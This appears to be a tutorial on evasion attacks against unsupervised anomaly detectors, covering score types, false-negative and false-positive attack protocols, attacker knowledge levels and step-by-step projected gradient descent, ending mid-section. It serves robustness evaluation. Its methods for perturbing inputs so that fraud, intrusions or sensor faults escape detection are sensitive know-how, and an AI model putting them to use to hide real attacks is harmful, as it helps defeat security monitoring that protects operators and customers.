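# Evasion attacks on unsupervised anomaly detectors: how to run them, bound them and measure the false negatives and false positives they cause

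## How an anomaly detector decides, and the two ways to fool it

An anomaly detector is a program that learns from examples what normal data look like so that it can find inputs that differ markedly from them, such as a fraudulent card payment, a scratched capsule on a production line or an odd pattern of traffic on a computer network. It gives each new input a number, called the anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a set limit. An evasion attack changes an input slightly so that a real anomaly raises no alarm or a normal input raises one.

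Evasion attacks predate modern deep learning. In the early 2000s, spammers evaded filters by adding innocent words to their messages, and from about 2013 researchers used gradients to compute small changes that fool classifiers, including neural networks. In *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023), Mohus and Li reviewed 86 papers on attacks against models that learn without labels and observed that these models had received less attention than classifiers.

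### Learning from normal data alone

Most anomaly detectors are trained without examples of what they are supposed to catch, because labelled anomalies are often unavailable and rarely cover every way something can go wrong. A factory may have thousands of photographs of good capsules, a handful of cracked ones, and none of the fault that will appear next year. So the usual approach is to fit a model to normal data and treat any departure from it as suspicious.

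*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point where the probability density of normal inputs, p⁺(x), is very low. Nobody knows p⁺ in practice, so the detector has to estimate from a sample, directly or indirectly, where the low-density regions are. This can work only if normal data are concentrated in a limited part of the input space, which the paper calls the concentration assumption, but anomalies need not be concentrated anywhere.

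Researchers disagree about what to call this set-up. Strictly, "unsupervised" training uses unlabelled data, which may include a few unnoticed anomalies. Many experiments instead train on data that someone has already checked and found normal. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, insist on calling that case "semi-supervised", while noting that others call it unsupervised; "one-class" is another name. Ruff and colleagues find "semi-supervised" confusing here and keep the word for training with at least some labelled examples, including anomalies. They also point out that unlabelled data and checked data lead to practically the same models, apart from how much contamination the designer has to allow for. "Unsupervised" is a convenient word for both cases because neither uses labelled anomalies in training,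 which is what matters to someone testing a detector.

### The score, the threshold and the two errors

Write s(x) for the anomaly score of an input x, with higher meaning more anomalous. (Some software returns the reverse, a normality score, so it pays to check the sign before doing anything else.) The detector raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Two things can then go wrong:

- A **false positive** is an alarm on a normal input. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm.
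- A **false negative** is an anomaly that raises no alarm. The false-negative rate is the share of anomalies that pass.

Statisticians speak of type I and type II errors, and engineers of false alarms and misses. A lower threshold trades misses for false alarms.

One can choose a threshold for a target false-positive rate using only normal data. For a target of 2%, one can score 1,000 held-out normal inputs and put the threshold just below the 20th-highest score. That threshold also determines the false-negative rate, but measuring it requires a test set with real anomalies, which may not represent future anomalies well.

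A medical example from Ruff and colleagues has all of these parts. They trained a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, to detect thyroid disease. The dataset had 3,772 records of six measurements each, and about 2.5% of the records were anomalous. Because missing a patient is worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up test, they set the method to leave roughly 15% of the training data outside the boundary. On the test set, it detected every case and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the healthy people.

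Two metrics summarise a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. A score of 100% is perfect, 50% is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the detector tends to rank anomalies as more normal than normal data. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) summarises what share of alarms are true as the threshold moves to catch more anomalies. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of anomalies in the test set, so the AUPRC depends on how common anomalies are.

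The thyroid detector had an AUROC of 99.2%, but at its operating threshold only around one alarm in seven would be true. Among 1,000 people, it would catch all of the roughly 25 patients and raise about 144 false alarms among the healthy. Ruff and colleagues recommend reporting both measures when there is no clear reason to prefer one.

### What the score measures

Detectors differ mainly in how they compute s(x), which is the computation an attacker targets. Most detectors in the literature on attacks belong to one of four families.

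**Reconstruction error.** The model compresses the input and then tries to rebuild it. Having practised only on normal data, it should rebuild anomalies badly, so the score is the size of the mistake. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with a linear projection onto the few directions in which the normal data vary most:

s(x) = ‖x − WᵀWx‖²

Here the rows of W are those directions, and x has had the training mean subtracted. An autoencoder replaces the projection with two neural networks, an encoder E and a decoder D:

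s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

Suppose two sensors monitor a pump, and in normal running the first reading varies between −5 and 5 while the second stays near 0. PCA with one component keeps the first reading and discards the second, so the anomaly score is the square of the second reading. With a threshold of 1, readings of (3, 1.2) score 1.44 and raise an alarm, but readings of (1000, 0) score 0. The detector rates the second pair as normal, even though nothing in the training data was close to it, because the score measures only distance from a line that extends forever in both directions.

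**Distance to stored examples.** A nearest-neighbour detector keeps the normal examples and measures how far a new input lies from the closest ones:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖, summed over the k nearest stored examples xᵢ

The function φ turns an input into a list of features. It may return simple tables of numbers unchanged, and for images it is usually a neural network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. There is no further model to fit.

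**Distance to a centre.** Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) trains a network φ to map normal inputs close to one fixed point c:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

The network can minimize this objective by mapping every input to c, which makes the training error zero but leaves the detector unable to detect anything. Designers prevent this collapse by restricting the network's architecture, adding a reconstruction task, or using other methods.

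**Likelihood.** A density model estimates how probable an input is under normal conditions, and the score is the negative logarithm of that estimate. In a normalizing flow, an invertible network f carries the data to a simple distribution with a known density q, usually a Gaussian:

s(x) = −log q(f(x)) − log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and its determinant corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space there. Flows compute the density exactly, but they often give anomalies a high likelihood even without an attacker. Ruff and colleagues cite work that attributes this to the networks' tendency to respond more to low-level detail than to content.

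In industrial image inspection, flows and nearest-neighbour methods commonly run on features from a pre-trained network instead of on pixels (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024, *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*). The attacker still changes pixels, and the change affects the score through the feature network.

The choice of detector family greatly affects detection even on clean data. Ruff and colleagues compared nine detectors on handwritten digits with artificial corruptions and on photographs of industrial products. On digits with changed brightness, eight detectors had an AUROC of 99% or more, while the ninth, a deep one-class model, had 13.7%. On defective zippers, the same type of model had 92.4% and an autoencoder had 35.0%. Each detector is sensitive to changes in some directions and nearly insensitive to changes in others, and nobody chose those directions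 deliberately.

A detector can also do well on clean data without its score responding to the anomaly itself. In the same study, a kernel density estimator (a likelihood method that places a small bump of probability on each training example) had the best result on images of wood, with an AUROC of 94.7%. But an analysis of which pixels drove its score on an image with a liquid stain pointed to the vertical grain of the wood instead of the stain. After a change that made the method less sensitive to the grain, the AUROC fell to 87%, which Ruff and colleagues consider more realistic. An attacker could try to evade a detector that relies on the grain by altering the grain and leaving the stain in place.

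### The two attacks

The attacker replaces x with x + δ, where δ is a small change, or perturbation. There are two goals:

- A **false-negative attack** starts from an anomaly and looks for a δ that lowers its score, ideally to the threshold or below.
- A **false-positive attack** starts from a normal input and looks for a δ that raises its score above the threshold.

Both are standard in current work. Cao and colleagues run them in one test, and *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) does the same for detectors that learn from only a few normal images. Attackers usually find δ with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient of the score.

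Both attacks are trivial in the pump example. Lowering the faulty pump's second reading by 0.25, from (3, 1.2) to (3, 0.95), reduces its score to about 0.90 and avoids the alarm. Raising a healthy pump's second reading from 0.8 to 1.05 increases its score from 0.64 to about 1.10 and sets off the alarm. Changing the first reading achieves nothing in either case.

By definition, neither attack changes the pump itself. Cao and colleagues require the perturbation to be too small to change whether the input is actually anomalous. If an attack on a photograph of a scratched capsule paints over the scratch, a low score is correct, and the result does not show a fault in the detector.

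To keep δ small, an evaluator sets a perturbation budget ε and a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. An L∞ budget of 2/255 lets the attacker shift every value by two of the 255 brightness steps, which gives an L2 length of about 3. An L2 budget of 3 allows almost the same change, but it also lets the attacker instead turn nine values from fully dark to fully bright, which the L∞ budget forbids.

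Attackers seek false negatives to get something past the detector, such as a fraudulent payment, a network intrusion or a defective batch of goods. False positives can also help an attacker, because of how people and systems respond to alarms. Ruff and colleagues describe a card company that automatically blocks a card at every alarm, so false alarms anger customers and lose revenue, which may be the attacker's aim. They also describe a bank whose analysts have time for only k alarms a day and therefore check the k highest scores. An attacker who pushes k harmless payments above a fraudulent one keeps the fraud off that list without altering the fraudulent payment. Where no fixed limit exists, a flood of false alarms may lead operators to raise the threshold or stop looking, so that the fraud again goes unnoticed.

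An evasion attack changes the inputs to a trained detector, while a poisoning attack corrupts the data used to train it. If enough doctored examples get into the supposedly normal training data, the model learns to treat them as normal, and later anomalies of that kind pass without any perturbation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the two separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In their review, Mohus and Li found poisoning attacks against most types of unsupervised model, but the work on autoencoders was mainly about evasion. The two attacks need separate tests, because a detector that tolerates some contamination in its training data may still fail against a small change to a test input.

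### Why a detector is a different target from a classifier

A classifier that separates cats from dogs trains on both, and its objective penalises mistakes on either, so the data constrain its output on both sides of the boundary. Ruff and colleagues write the objective of one-class detection in the same form, with one term for inputs presumed normal and another for labelled examples, but in the unsupervised case the second term is an empty sum. The data therefore don't require the score to be high anywhere. Any high scores away from the normal examples come from the designer's assumptions, such as a preference for the smallest ball that encloses the data, or from properties of the architecture. This explains both the pump at (1000, 0) and the risk of collapse in Deep SVDD. A false-negative attack starts in the region that the data leave unconstrained.

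*PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on defending image detectors, calls the absence of anomalies in training the primary obstacle to robustness. This absence seems to explain why detectors are hard to defend more fully than why they are vulnerable, since small perturbations also fool classifiers, which train on plenty of examples of every class. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked examples, but a detector that has no anomalies to train on cannot train on attacked ones. Some defences therefore generate artificial anomalies.

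A detector's output also differs from a classifier's. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label. A detector ranks inputs by score, and someone then sets the threshold above which they are flagged. If an attack cuts an anomaly's score from 40 to 12, a detector with a threshold of 15 misses it. With a threshold of 10, the detector still flags the anomaly, but it may now rank below hundreds of normal inputs in the analysts' queue.

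## Deciding which inputs are attacked and what the attacker knows

Before attacking an anomaly detector, an evaluator has to choose whether to perturb the normal inputs in the test set, the anomalies, or both. This choice can change whether the detector appears robust. The evaluator also has to decide what the attacker knows about the detector and which parts of the input the attacker can alter.

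### Three protocols

Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, compared three protocols on the same detectors:

- Perturb only the normal inputs, to raise their scores. The 2020 evaluation of ARAE, a detector based on an autoencoder, worked this way.
- Perturb only the anomalies, to lower their scores. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, did this with sensor data from an industrial testbed. Their anomalies were periods of deliberate physical interference with the equipment, which an attacker would want to disguise.
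- Perturb every input in the direction that hurts the detector. Lo and colleagues recommend this one.

The third protocol needs only one objective. The attacker looks for the δ within the budget that maximises y · s(x + δ), where y is +1 for a normal input and −1 for an anomaly. *PatchGuard* and *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* both use this objective. *PatchGuard* also applies it to the map of scores that locates defects in an image, raising the scores for normal images and lowering them for anomalous ones.

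For their comparison, Lo and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of a single class, such as the digit 8, and tested whether the models could flag images of the other nine. They repeated this with each class as the normal one and averaged the AUROC. Anomalies made up half of each test set. The L∞ budget was 25/255 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 16/255 for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The table gives the average AUROC in percent for an ordinary autoencoder, one with adversarial training on normal images, and PrincipaLS, the paper's own defence, which adds a restriction on the autoencoder's internal code.

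| Dataset and detector | No attack | Normal inputs only | Anomalies only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 96.4 | 16.7 | 93.9 | 5.1 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 96.1 | 74.5 | 75.3 | 35.7 |
| MNIST, PrincipaLS | 97.3 | 90.5 | 88.1 | 70.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no defence | 89.2 | 28.4 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training | 89.0 | 65.6 | 67.7 | 36.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PrincipaLS | 90.9 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 61.3 |

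On MNIST, the undefended autoencoder ranks last when the attacker perturbs normal inputs and first when the attacker perturbs anomalies. Adversarial training raises its AUROC by 58 points in the first case and lowers it by almost 19 points in the second, so someone who tested only attacks on anomalies would conclude that the detector barely needs a defence. Fashion-MNIST gives the same ranking, although PrincipaLS is within a point of the undefended detector on attacked anomalies. On small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), PrincipaLS does best under all three protocols, but those results are weak evidence because the undefended detector has an AUROC of only 55.0% there even without an attack.

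Lo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the lack of anomalies in the training data. At each step, adversarial training perturbs a normal image to raise its reconstruction error, then adjusts the network to lower that error. This trains the network to give low scores across a wider region around the normal data, but not to give high scores to anomalies. An anomaly near that region may then need only a small change to get a low score.

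Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a two-dimensional example in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* They trained a small network to separate normal points from outliers. Attacking the normal points during training enlarged the region that the network classed as normal, while attacking the outliers instead tightened the region's boundary wherever there were outliers nearby. They conclude that robustness to attacks on normal points may conflict with robustness to attacks on outliers.

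The choice of protocol also bears on a dispute about whether adversarial training helps. According to Lo and colleagues, Goodge and colleagues claim that it does not apply to novelty detection. On MNIST, adversarial training makes the detector worse when only anomalies are attacked, which is consistent with that claim. When both normal and anomalous inputs are attacked, it raises the AUROC from 5.1% to 35.7%, a large gain but still worse than guessing.

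### Why attacking both sides does so much more damage

The adversarially trained MNIST detector has an AUROC of about 75% under either one-sided attack but only 35.7% under the joint attack. The joint attack lowers it further because AUROC compares the score of an anomaly with that of a normal input, and the attacker can change both. Suppose an anomaly scores 5, a normal input scores 2, and the attacker can move any score by 2. Lowering the anomaly's score to 3 or raising the normal input's score to 4 still leaves the anomaly with the higher score, but doing both reverses their order. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe this as effectively doubling the attacker's budget.

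At a fixed threshold there is no such interaction, because the false-negative rate depends only on the attacked anomalies and the false-positive rate only on the attacked normal inputs. A joint attack therefore gives the same two error rates as two separate attacks.

Lo and colleagues prefer the joint attack because it is the strongest. It is useful for comparing defences because it exposes those that protect only normal or only anomalous inputs. But it assumes that the attacker controls every input, which is often unrealistic. A card fraudster can alter their own payments but not those of other customers. Someone who has broken into a factory's control network may be able to alter readings during both faults and normal running. An evaluation of a particular system should therefore give most weight to the inputs its attackers could reach.

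Reporting results for every choice of attacked inputs is safest. Azizmalayeri and colleagues give each detector's AUROC with no inputs attacked, with only normal inputs attacked, with only outliers attacked, and with both attacked. Li and colleagues attack only the normal inputs, then only the anomalies, in a synthetic test set of 4,000 normal inputs and 1,000 anomalies, and track AUROC and AUPRC as the perturbation grows.

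Azizmalayeri and colleagues' results show that the bias can also run in the opposite direction. They studied out-of-distribution detection, a related task in which a system must detect inputs unlike those its classifier trained on. Some of these systems do train on outliers, and one of them, ATOM, had defences only against attacks on outliers. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the normal data and a budget of 8/255, ATOM had an AUROC of 72.8% when only outliers were attacked, close to the 73.9% of ATD, the paper's own defence. When the normal images were attacked instead, ATD had 73.4% and ATOM had 8.9%.

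Even without any defence, the formula for the score can determine whether attacks on normal inputs or attacks on outliers are more effective. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested two scores computed from the same type of image network, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. One score is the classifier's confidence in its top class, and the other is based on the distance between the image's features and the average of the nearest class. Both had an AUROC above 97% on clean data. Attacks on normal images reduced the AUROC to 44.8% for the confidence score and 13.6% for the distance score. Attacks on outliers reduced it to 17.2% and 49.5%, respectively.

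### Which anomalies to start from

A false-negative attack needs real anomalies as starting points, and the result applies only to similar anomalies. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) measures how misleading it can be to generalize further. The study tested four network intrusion detectors, with two unsupervised detectors for reference, on a corrected version of the public traffic dataset CIC-IDS2017. At a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, detection rates were 24 to 72 percentage points higher for perturbed versions of known attacks than for attack families absent from training.

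A slightly altered known attack stays close to the original, but a new kind of attack may lie far from it. Although unsupervised detectors train on no attacks, their designers may have chosen settings that work well on familiar ones. False-negative results are therefore worth reporting separately for each type of anomaly, along with a clean test on types that played no part in the design.

### What the attacker knows

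Evaluations usually assume one of four levels of knowledge:

- A white-box attacker has the detector itself, including its trained parameters, and can compute the gradient of the score.
- A transfer attacker does not have the detector. They train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute, and try the result on the real detector.
- An attacker with score queries can submit inputs and read the exact score of each.
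- An attacker with decisions only can submit inputs and learn whether each one raised an alarm.

An attacker without access to gradients can estimate them by querying the anomaly score, but this can take many queries. The attacker changes one feature slightly, sees how much the score changes, and repeats this for every feature. Each gradient takes 83 queries for a record of 82 sensor readings and 150,529 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, counting one query for the unchanged input. Methods that try random directions need fewer queries but give a rougher estimate.

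An attacker who sees only the detector's decisions can start from a normal input that passes and move it towards the anomaly they want to hide. If each query halves the remaining interval, ten queries can locate a point where the alarm starts, with an error of about a thousandth of the distance between the two inputs. The attacker can then search along the boundary for a point closer to the anomaly.

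Both methods assume that the attacker can query the detector freely, which is a strange assumption when the detector's purpose is to alert someone. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) rules out queries for its less informed attacker because any query might raise the alarm. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can query it offline without that risk. An evaluation should therefore specify how many queries the attacker may make and how many alarms they can set off before someone responds.

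A transfer attack is often more plausible because the normal data needed to train a substitute may be easy to collect. In the study by Erba and colleagues, the less informed attacker knows only the detector's general approach. This attacker listens to a water system's sensor traffic and trains a network on it.

The labels "black-box" and "white-box" alone are not enough to compare two results. Papers use "black-box" for any of the last three levels. Lo and colleagues use it for a transfer attack, and Erba and colleagues use it for an attacker who can't make queries. The white-box attacker in Erba and colleagues' work knows every parameter but uses no gradients, and repeatedly checks candidate readings against the detector's reconstruction errors.

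The attacker's knowledge can change a ranking of detectors as much as the choice of inputs can. Lo and colleagues ran MI-FGSM, a gradient attack with momentum, both directly on each detector and transferred from a substitute detector with a different design. On MNIST, the undefended autoencoder had an AUROC of 2.2% under the direct attack and 79.0% under the transferred one. With adversarial training, the figures were 36.9% and 69.1%, so the training helps greatly against a white-box attacker but appears to do harm against a transfer attacker. Under the transferred attack, the adversarially trained detector also did slightly worse than the undefended one on three of the other four datasets.

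Transfer attacks can still do serious damage. On CIFAR-10, the transferred attack cut the undefended detector's AUROC from 55.0% to 22.7%. But a detector may withstand a transfer attack only because the substitute model was a poor match for it. A white-box attacker can do everything a less informed one can, so the white-box test is the natural starting point for judging a detector. Tests with less informed attackers then help to estimate how much of the white-box damage a realistic attacker could achieve.

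### What the attacker can read and change

Knowledge of the model is separate from access to the data. Erba and colleagues consider a plant in which local controllers send sensor readings to a central computer that feeds the detector. They distinguish three attackers:

- One has broken into the central system and can read and change every reading.
- One can read all the traffic but can change only the readings from one substation.
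- One can both read and change only the readings from one substation.

The second and third attackers can change at most k of the n readings, which is a limit in the L0 norm (the number of features that differ). Who picks the k readings also matters. Erba and colleagues test a case favourable to the attacker, who controls the most useful sensors, and another in which the plant's wiring determines the set. The first is closer to a worst case, and the second estimates what an attacker could do with one compromised substation.

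### A transfer experiment in detail

Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, used a transfer attack to test whether secret random choices inside a detector protect it. Their detector, GOAD, works through a side task. It applies M transformations to each input, such as rotations and shifts for images, and a network learns from normal data to identify which transformation produced each result. The network should do this less well on anomalies, so the score is high when it gives the correct answers a low probability:

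s(x) = −Σ log P(m | T(x, m)), summed over the M transformations

Here T(x, m) is the input after transformation m, and P is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer.

Bergman and Hoshen's experiment used three networks. A and B used the same transformations but started training from different random parameters. C used a different random set of transformations. For CIFAR-10, each set contained 8 of 72 possible transformations. The attacker knew the architecture and the normal training data, and ran PGD on network A to make anomalies look normal. Bergman and Hoshen then measured how much more often each network correctly identified the transformations of the attacked anomalies.

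| Dataset | Rise on A (attacked directly) | Rise on B (same transformations) | Rise on C (other transformations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3% |
| KDD | 3.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the protection in these results came from the attacker not having the exact trained network. Hiding the transformations added less, although *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data* presents the results as evidence for the benefit of random transformations. Network B separates the two, because it differs from A only in its random starting parameters. On CIFAR-10, the effect fell by 7.8 points between A and B and by another 2 points between B and C. On KDD, a dataset of network connections, it fell by 2.4 and then 1.1 points.

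The experiment also doesn't test a more capable attacker who knows that the transformations are random. Such an attacker could train several networks with different sets of transformations and look for one perturbation that works on all of them. Bergman and Hoshen point out that an attacker would need examples that generalise in this way, but they ran PGD only against network A.

These percentages count how often the network's top answer is correct, but the score depends on the probabilities, so the percentages are not false-negative rates. Suppose that, for each of 8 transformations, an attack raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.45 to 0.50, enough to overtake a rival answer. The network goes from no correct answers to 8, yet the score falls only from 6.4 to 5.5. If the attack instead raises each probability from 0.01 to 0.30 while a rival answer stays ahead, the number of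 correct answers stays at zero, but the score falls from 36.8 to 9.6. To find out how many anomalies would pass, one has to compare the attacked scores with a threshold.

Intrusions make up about 80% of the records in this version of the KDD dataset, so the evaluation treats them as normal and ordinary traffic as the anomaly. The attack therefore tried to make ordinary traffic resemble intrusions, the opposite of what an intruder would want. PGD also generally failed on the tabular datasets, even against the network it was computed on, so there was little effect to transfer.

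### The true label must stay the same

Under every protocol, an attack must not change whether an input is really anomalous, but what this requires depends on where the label comes from.

Evaluators normally use the photograph to judge whether a product is scratched, so a person who inspects the attacked image of a scratched product should still find the scratch. In a false-positive attack, the perturbation must not add anything that an inspector would reasonably call a defect.

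A transaction's label depends on what the payment does. A fraudster might change the payment's timing or split it into parts, but the money still has to reach the fraudster. If PGD lowers the score by reducing a theft of $4,000 to $4, the attack has mostly removed the fraud. Likewise, a harmless payment altered in a false-positive attack must remain one that an honest customer could make.

A sensor reading differs from both because the physical state of the plant determines its label. In the attacks that Erba and colleagues study, the physical process is anomalous and the attacker forges its readings. An overflowing tank keeps overflowing whatever its level sensor reports, so even a large change to the reading preserves the label. But if the attacker can replace every reading with a recording from a normal day, the detector may receive nothing that distinguishes the anomaly from normal operation.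 A miss then reflects the security of the sensor network more than the quality of the detector, so limits on which readings the attacker can change matter more here than limits on the size of each change. For images, the label depends on what remains visible, so evaluators mostly preserve it by keeping the perturbation budget small.

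## Running projected gradient descent on an anomaly score

At each step, projected gradient descent (PGD) computes how the anomaly score responds to a tiny change in each feature, moves the input a short distance in the direction that shifts the score as the attacker wants, and pulls the input back inside the perturbation budget if necessary. PGD uses the same kind of derivatives as neural network training, but to adjust the input rather than the network's parameters.

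### The algorithm

Cao and colleagues run PGD on every type of detector they test, using the objective of the joint attack: maximise y · s(x′), where y is +1 for a normal input and −1 for an anomaly. The evaluator chooses a norm, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps N, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Start from x₀ = x, or from x plus random noise that stays within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g = y · ∇s(xₜ), which lists the derivative of the objective with respect to each feature.
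3. Take a step. For an L∞ budget, move to xₜ + α · sign(g), which shifts each feature by α up or down. For an L2 budget, move to xₜ + α · g/‖g‖₂, a step of total length α.
4. Project back into the budget. Let δ be the difference between the new point and the original x. For L∞, cut each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For L2, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its length exceeds ε.
5. Clip each feature to its valid range, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel.
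6. Score the new point, and store it if its objective is the highest so far.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until N steps are done, then return the stored point.

Both step rules are cases of the general PGD step in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), which moves in the direction of steepest increase for a given norm and measures the step's length in that norm. Under an L∞ limit, moving one feature leaves the others as much room as before, so the fastest gain comes from moving every feature by the full amount, however small its derivative. Under an L2 limit, the changes share a total length, so most of it should go to the features with large derivatives. If the gradient is (3, 0.1), the L∞ step is (α, α) and the L2 step is about (α, 0.03α).

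Without the projection, N steps could change a feature by as much as Nα. The update rule in *PatchGuard* omits the projection, although the paper's definition of an adversarial example includes the limit. Anyone who implemented the rule literally and ran 1,000 steps could go far over that limit. Clipping after the projection keeps the input within the limit because the original input is valid, so clipping can only move a feature back towards its original value.

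Many image networks first subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. It is simplest to treat this normalisation as part of s and attack the original pixels. If the attack runs on the normalised values instead, ε and α must be divided by the same standard deviation, as in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a pixel budget of 8/255 becomes 32/255.

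Steps have to be long enough to cross the allowed region and short enough to settle inside it. A feature that starts from random noise may have to move 2ε, so the number of steps N times the step size α should be at least 2ε. With 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, α should be at least 0.8/255. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) describes sign-based attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to the step size. Its variant of PGD draws the step size at random, and it beat ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation.

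When to stop the attack depends on the metric. If the metric depends only on whether the detector raises an alarm, the attack can stop as soon as the score crosses the threshold. For AUROC, it should run for all its iterations, because each further drop in an anomaly's score may rank it below additional normal inputs.

Libraries such as *Torchattacks* (2020) provide PGD with settings for the budget, step size, number of steps and random start. But they are mostly written for classifiers and maximise a loss computed from the model's output and the correct class. To attack a detector, the evaluator has to replace that loss with y · s(x′).

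### An example by hand

Suppose two sensors should always agree, so that normal data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. The anomaly score is the distance from that line:

s(x) = |x₁ − x₂| / √2

The detector raises an alarm above 0.9. The anomaly (2, 0) scores 1.414. Its first reading is too high and its second too low, so the gradient of the score is (0.707, −0.707). A false-negative attack moves against it, lowering the first reading and raising the second. With an L∞ step size of 0.1, each step lowers the score by 0.141:

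| Step | Readings | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.0, 0.0) | 1.414 | yes |
| 1 | (1.9, 0.1) | 1.273 | yes |
| 2 | (1.8, 0.2) | 1.131 | yes |
| 3 | (1.7, 0.3) | 0.990 | yes |
| 4 | (1.6, 0.4) | 0.849 | no |

The fourth step goes further than it needs to. Changing both readings by ε gives a score of (2 − 2ε)/√2, which falls to 0.9 when ε is 0.364. With that budget, the projection would shorten the fourth step and the anomaly would just pass. With a budget of 0.35, no attack could succeed, because the lowest reachable score is 0.919.

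An L2 budget of 0.5 isn't enough either. The score is a straight-line distance, so a change of length 0.5 can lower it by at most 0.5, to 0.914. The attacker needs a change of length 0.514, which means changing each reading by 0.364.

A false-positive attack can start from the normal input (1, 1), which scores 0. Moving the two readings by ε in opposite directions gives a score of 2ε/√2, so a false alarm requires an L∞ budget just above 0.636. This is larger than the budget for the false-negative attack because the normal input's score starts 0.9 from the threshold and the anomaly's only 0.514.

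The example also shows why step 6 stores the best point. With a budget of 1.2 and steps of 0.3, the anomaly reaches (1.1, 0.9) on the third step and scores 0.141. The fourth step overshoots the line to (0.8, 1.2), where the score is 0.283. The fifth returns to (1.1, 0.9), and the attack keeps alternating between these two points. Cao and colleagues and Lo and colleagues both define the attacked input as the last point, so in a case like this the result would depend on whether the number of steps was odd or even. Storing the best point takes almost no extra computation, since the attack already computes the score to get the gradient.

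### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is PGD with a single step as long as the whole budget and no random start:

x′ = x + ε · y · sign(∇s(x)), clipped to valid values

The single-step gradient attack dates from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). According to *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), Kurakin and colleagues extended it to the basic iterative method, which takes many small steps and clips after each one. Madry and colleagues then introduced PGD and described the basic iterative method as essentially the same. The library's PGD has one additional setting, which turns on a random start.

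When the score is linear along the path, one step works as well as many. In the sensor example, FGSM with a budget of 0.4 reaches (1.6, 0.4) in one step, while PGD takes four steps to get there. But FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point, so it does not adjust when the slope changes. With a budget of 2, it moves the anomaly from (2, 0) across the line to (0, 2), where the score is 1.414 again. PGD with the same budget can stop near the line, where the score is close to 0.

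The anomaly scores of real detectors curve enough for PGD to do much more damage than FGSM. Lo and colleagues ran both attacks, with the same budgets, on an undefended autoencoder. FGSM reduced AUROC to 35.0% on MNIST and 46.9% on Fashion-MNIST, while PGD reduced it to 5.1% and 8.8%. Someone who ran only FGSM would see that the detector was badly damaged, but not that PGD can almost completely reverse its ranking. In their experiments, adding more PGD steps had little further effect, while raising ε had a large one.

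### Differentiating the score the detector really uses

A reconstruction score compares an input with the detector's reconstruction of it, and both change during the attack. It is easy to mistakenly measure the distance from the clean input to the reconstruction of the attacked input.

In the sensor example, this mistake makes the attack fail. A one-component PCA model reconstructs (2, 0) as (1, 1), which is already the closest point on the line to (2, 0). No small change can bring the reconstruction closer to the clean input, so the gradient is zero and the anomaly stays where it is. For the normal input (1, 1), the mistaken objective increases as the reconstruction moves away from (1, 1), so the attack raises or lowers both readings together, say to (1.5, 1.5). The detector gives this point a score of 0.

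Lo and colleagues measured the effect of the same error on autoencoders for MNIST. On the undefended model, the mistaken attack was only slightly weaker than the correct one, leaving an AUROC of 10.6% instead of 5.1%. On the adversarially trained model, the mistaken attack left an AUROC of 86.3% and the correct one 35.7%. An evaluator using the wrong objective would have concluded that adversarial training nearly solves the problem.

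They also tried an attack on the encoder's output, using the distance between the codes for the attacked and clean inputs as the score. Under the signed objective, the attacker minimizes this distance for an anomaly. The distance starts at zero, so the attacker does best by leaving the input unchanged. The undefended model's AUROC stayed at 77.3%.

### The zero-gradient start

False-positive attacks on reconstruction error have a further difficulty. Write r(x) for the difference between an input and its reconstruction. The squared error and its gradient are

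s(x) = ‖r(x)‖² and ∇s(x) = 2 J(x)ᵀ r(x)

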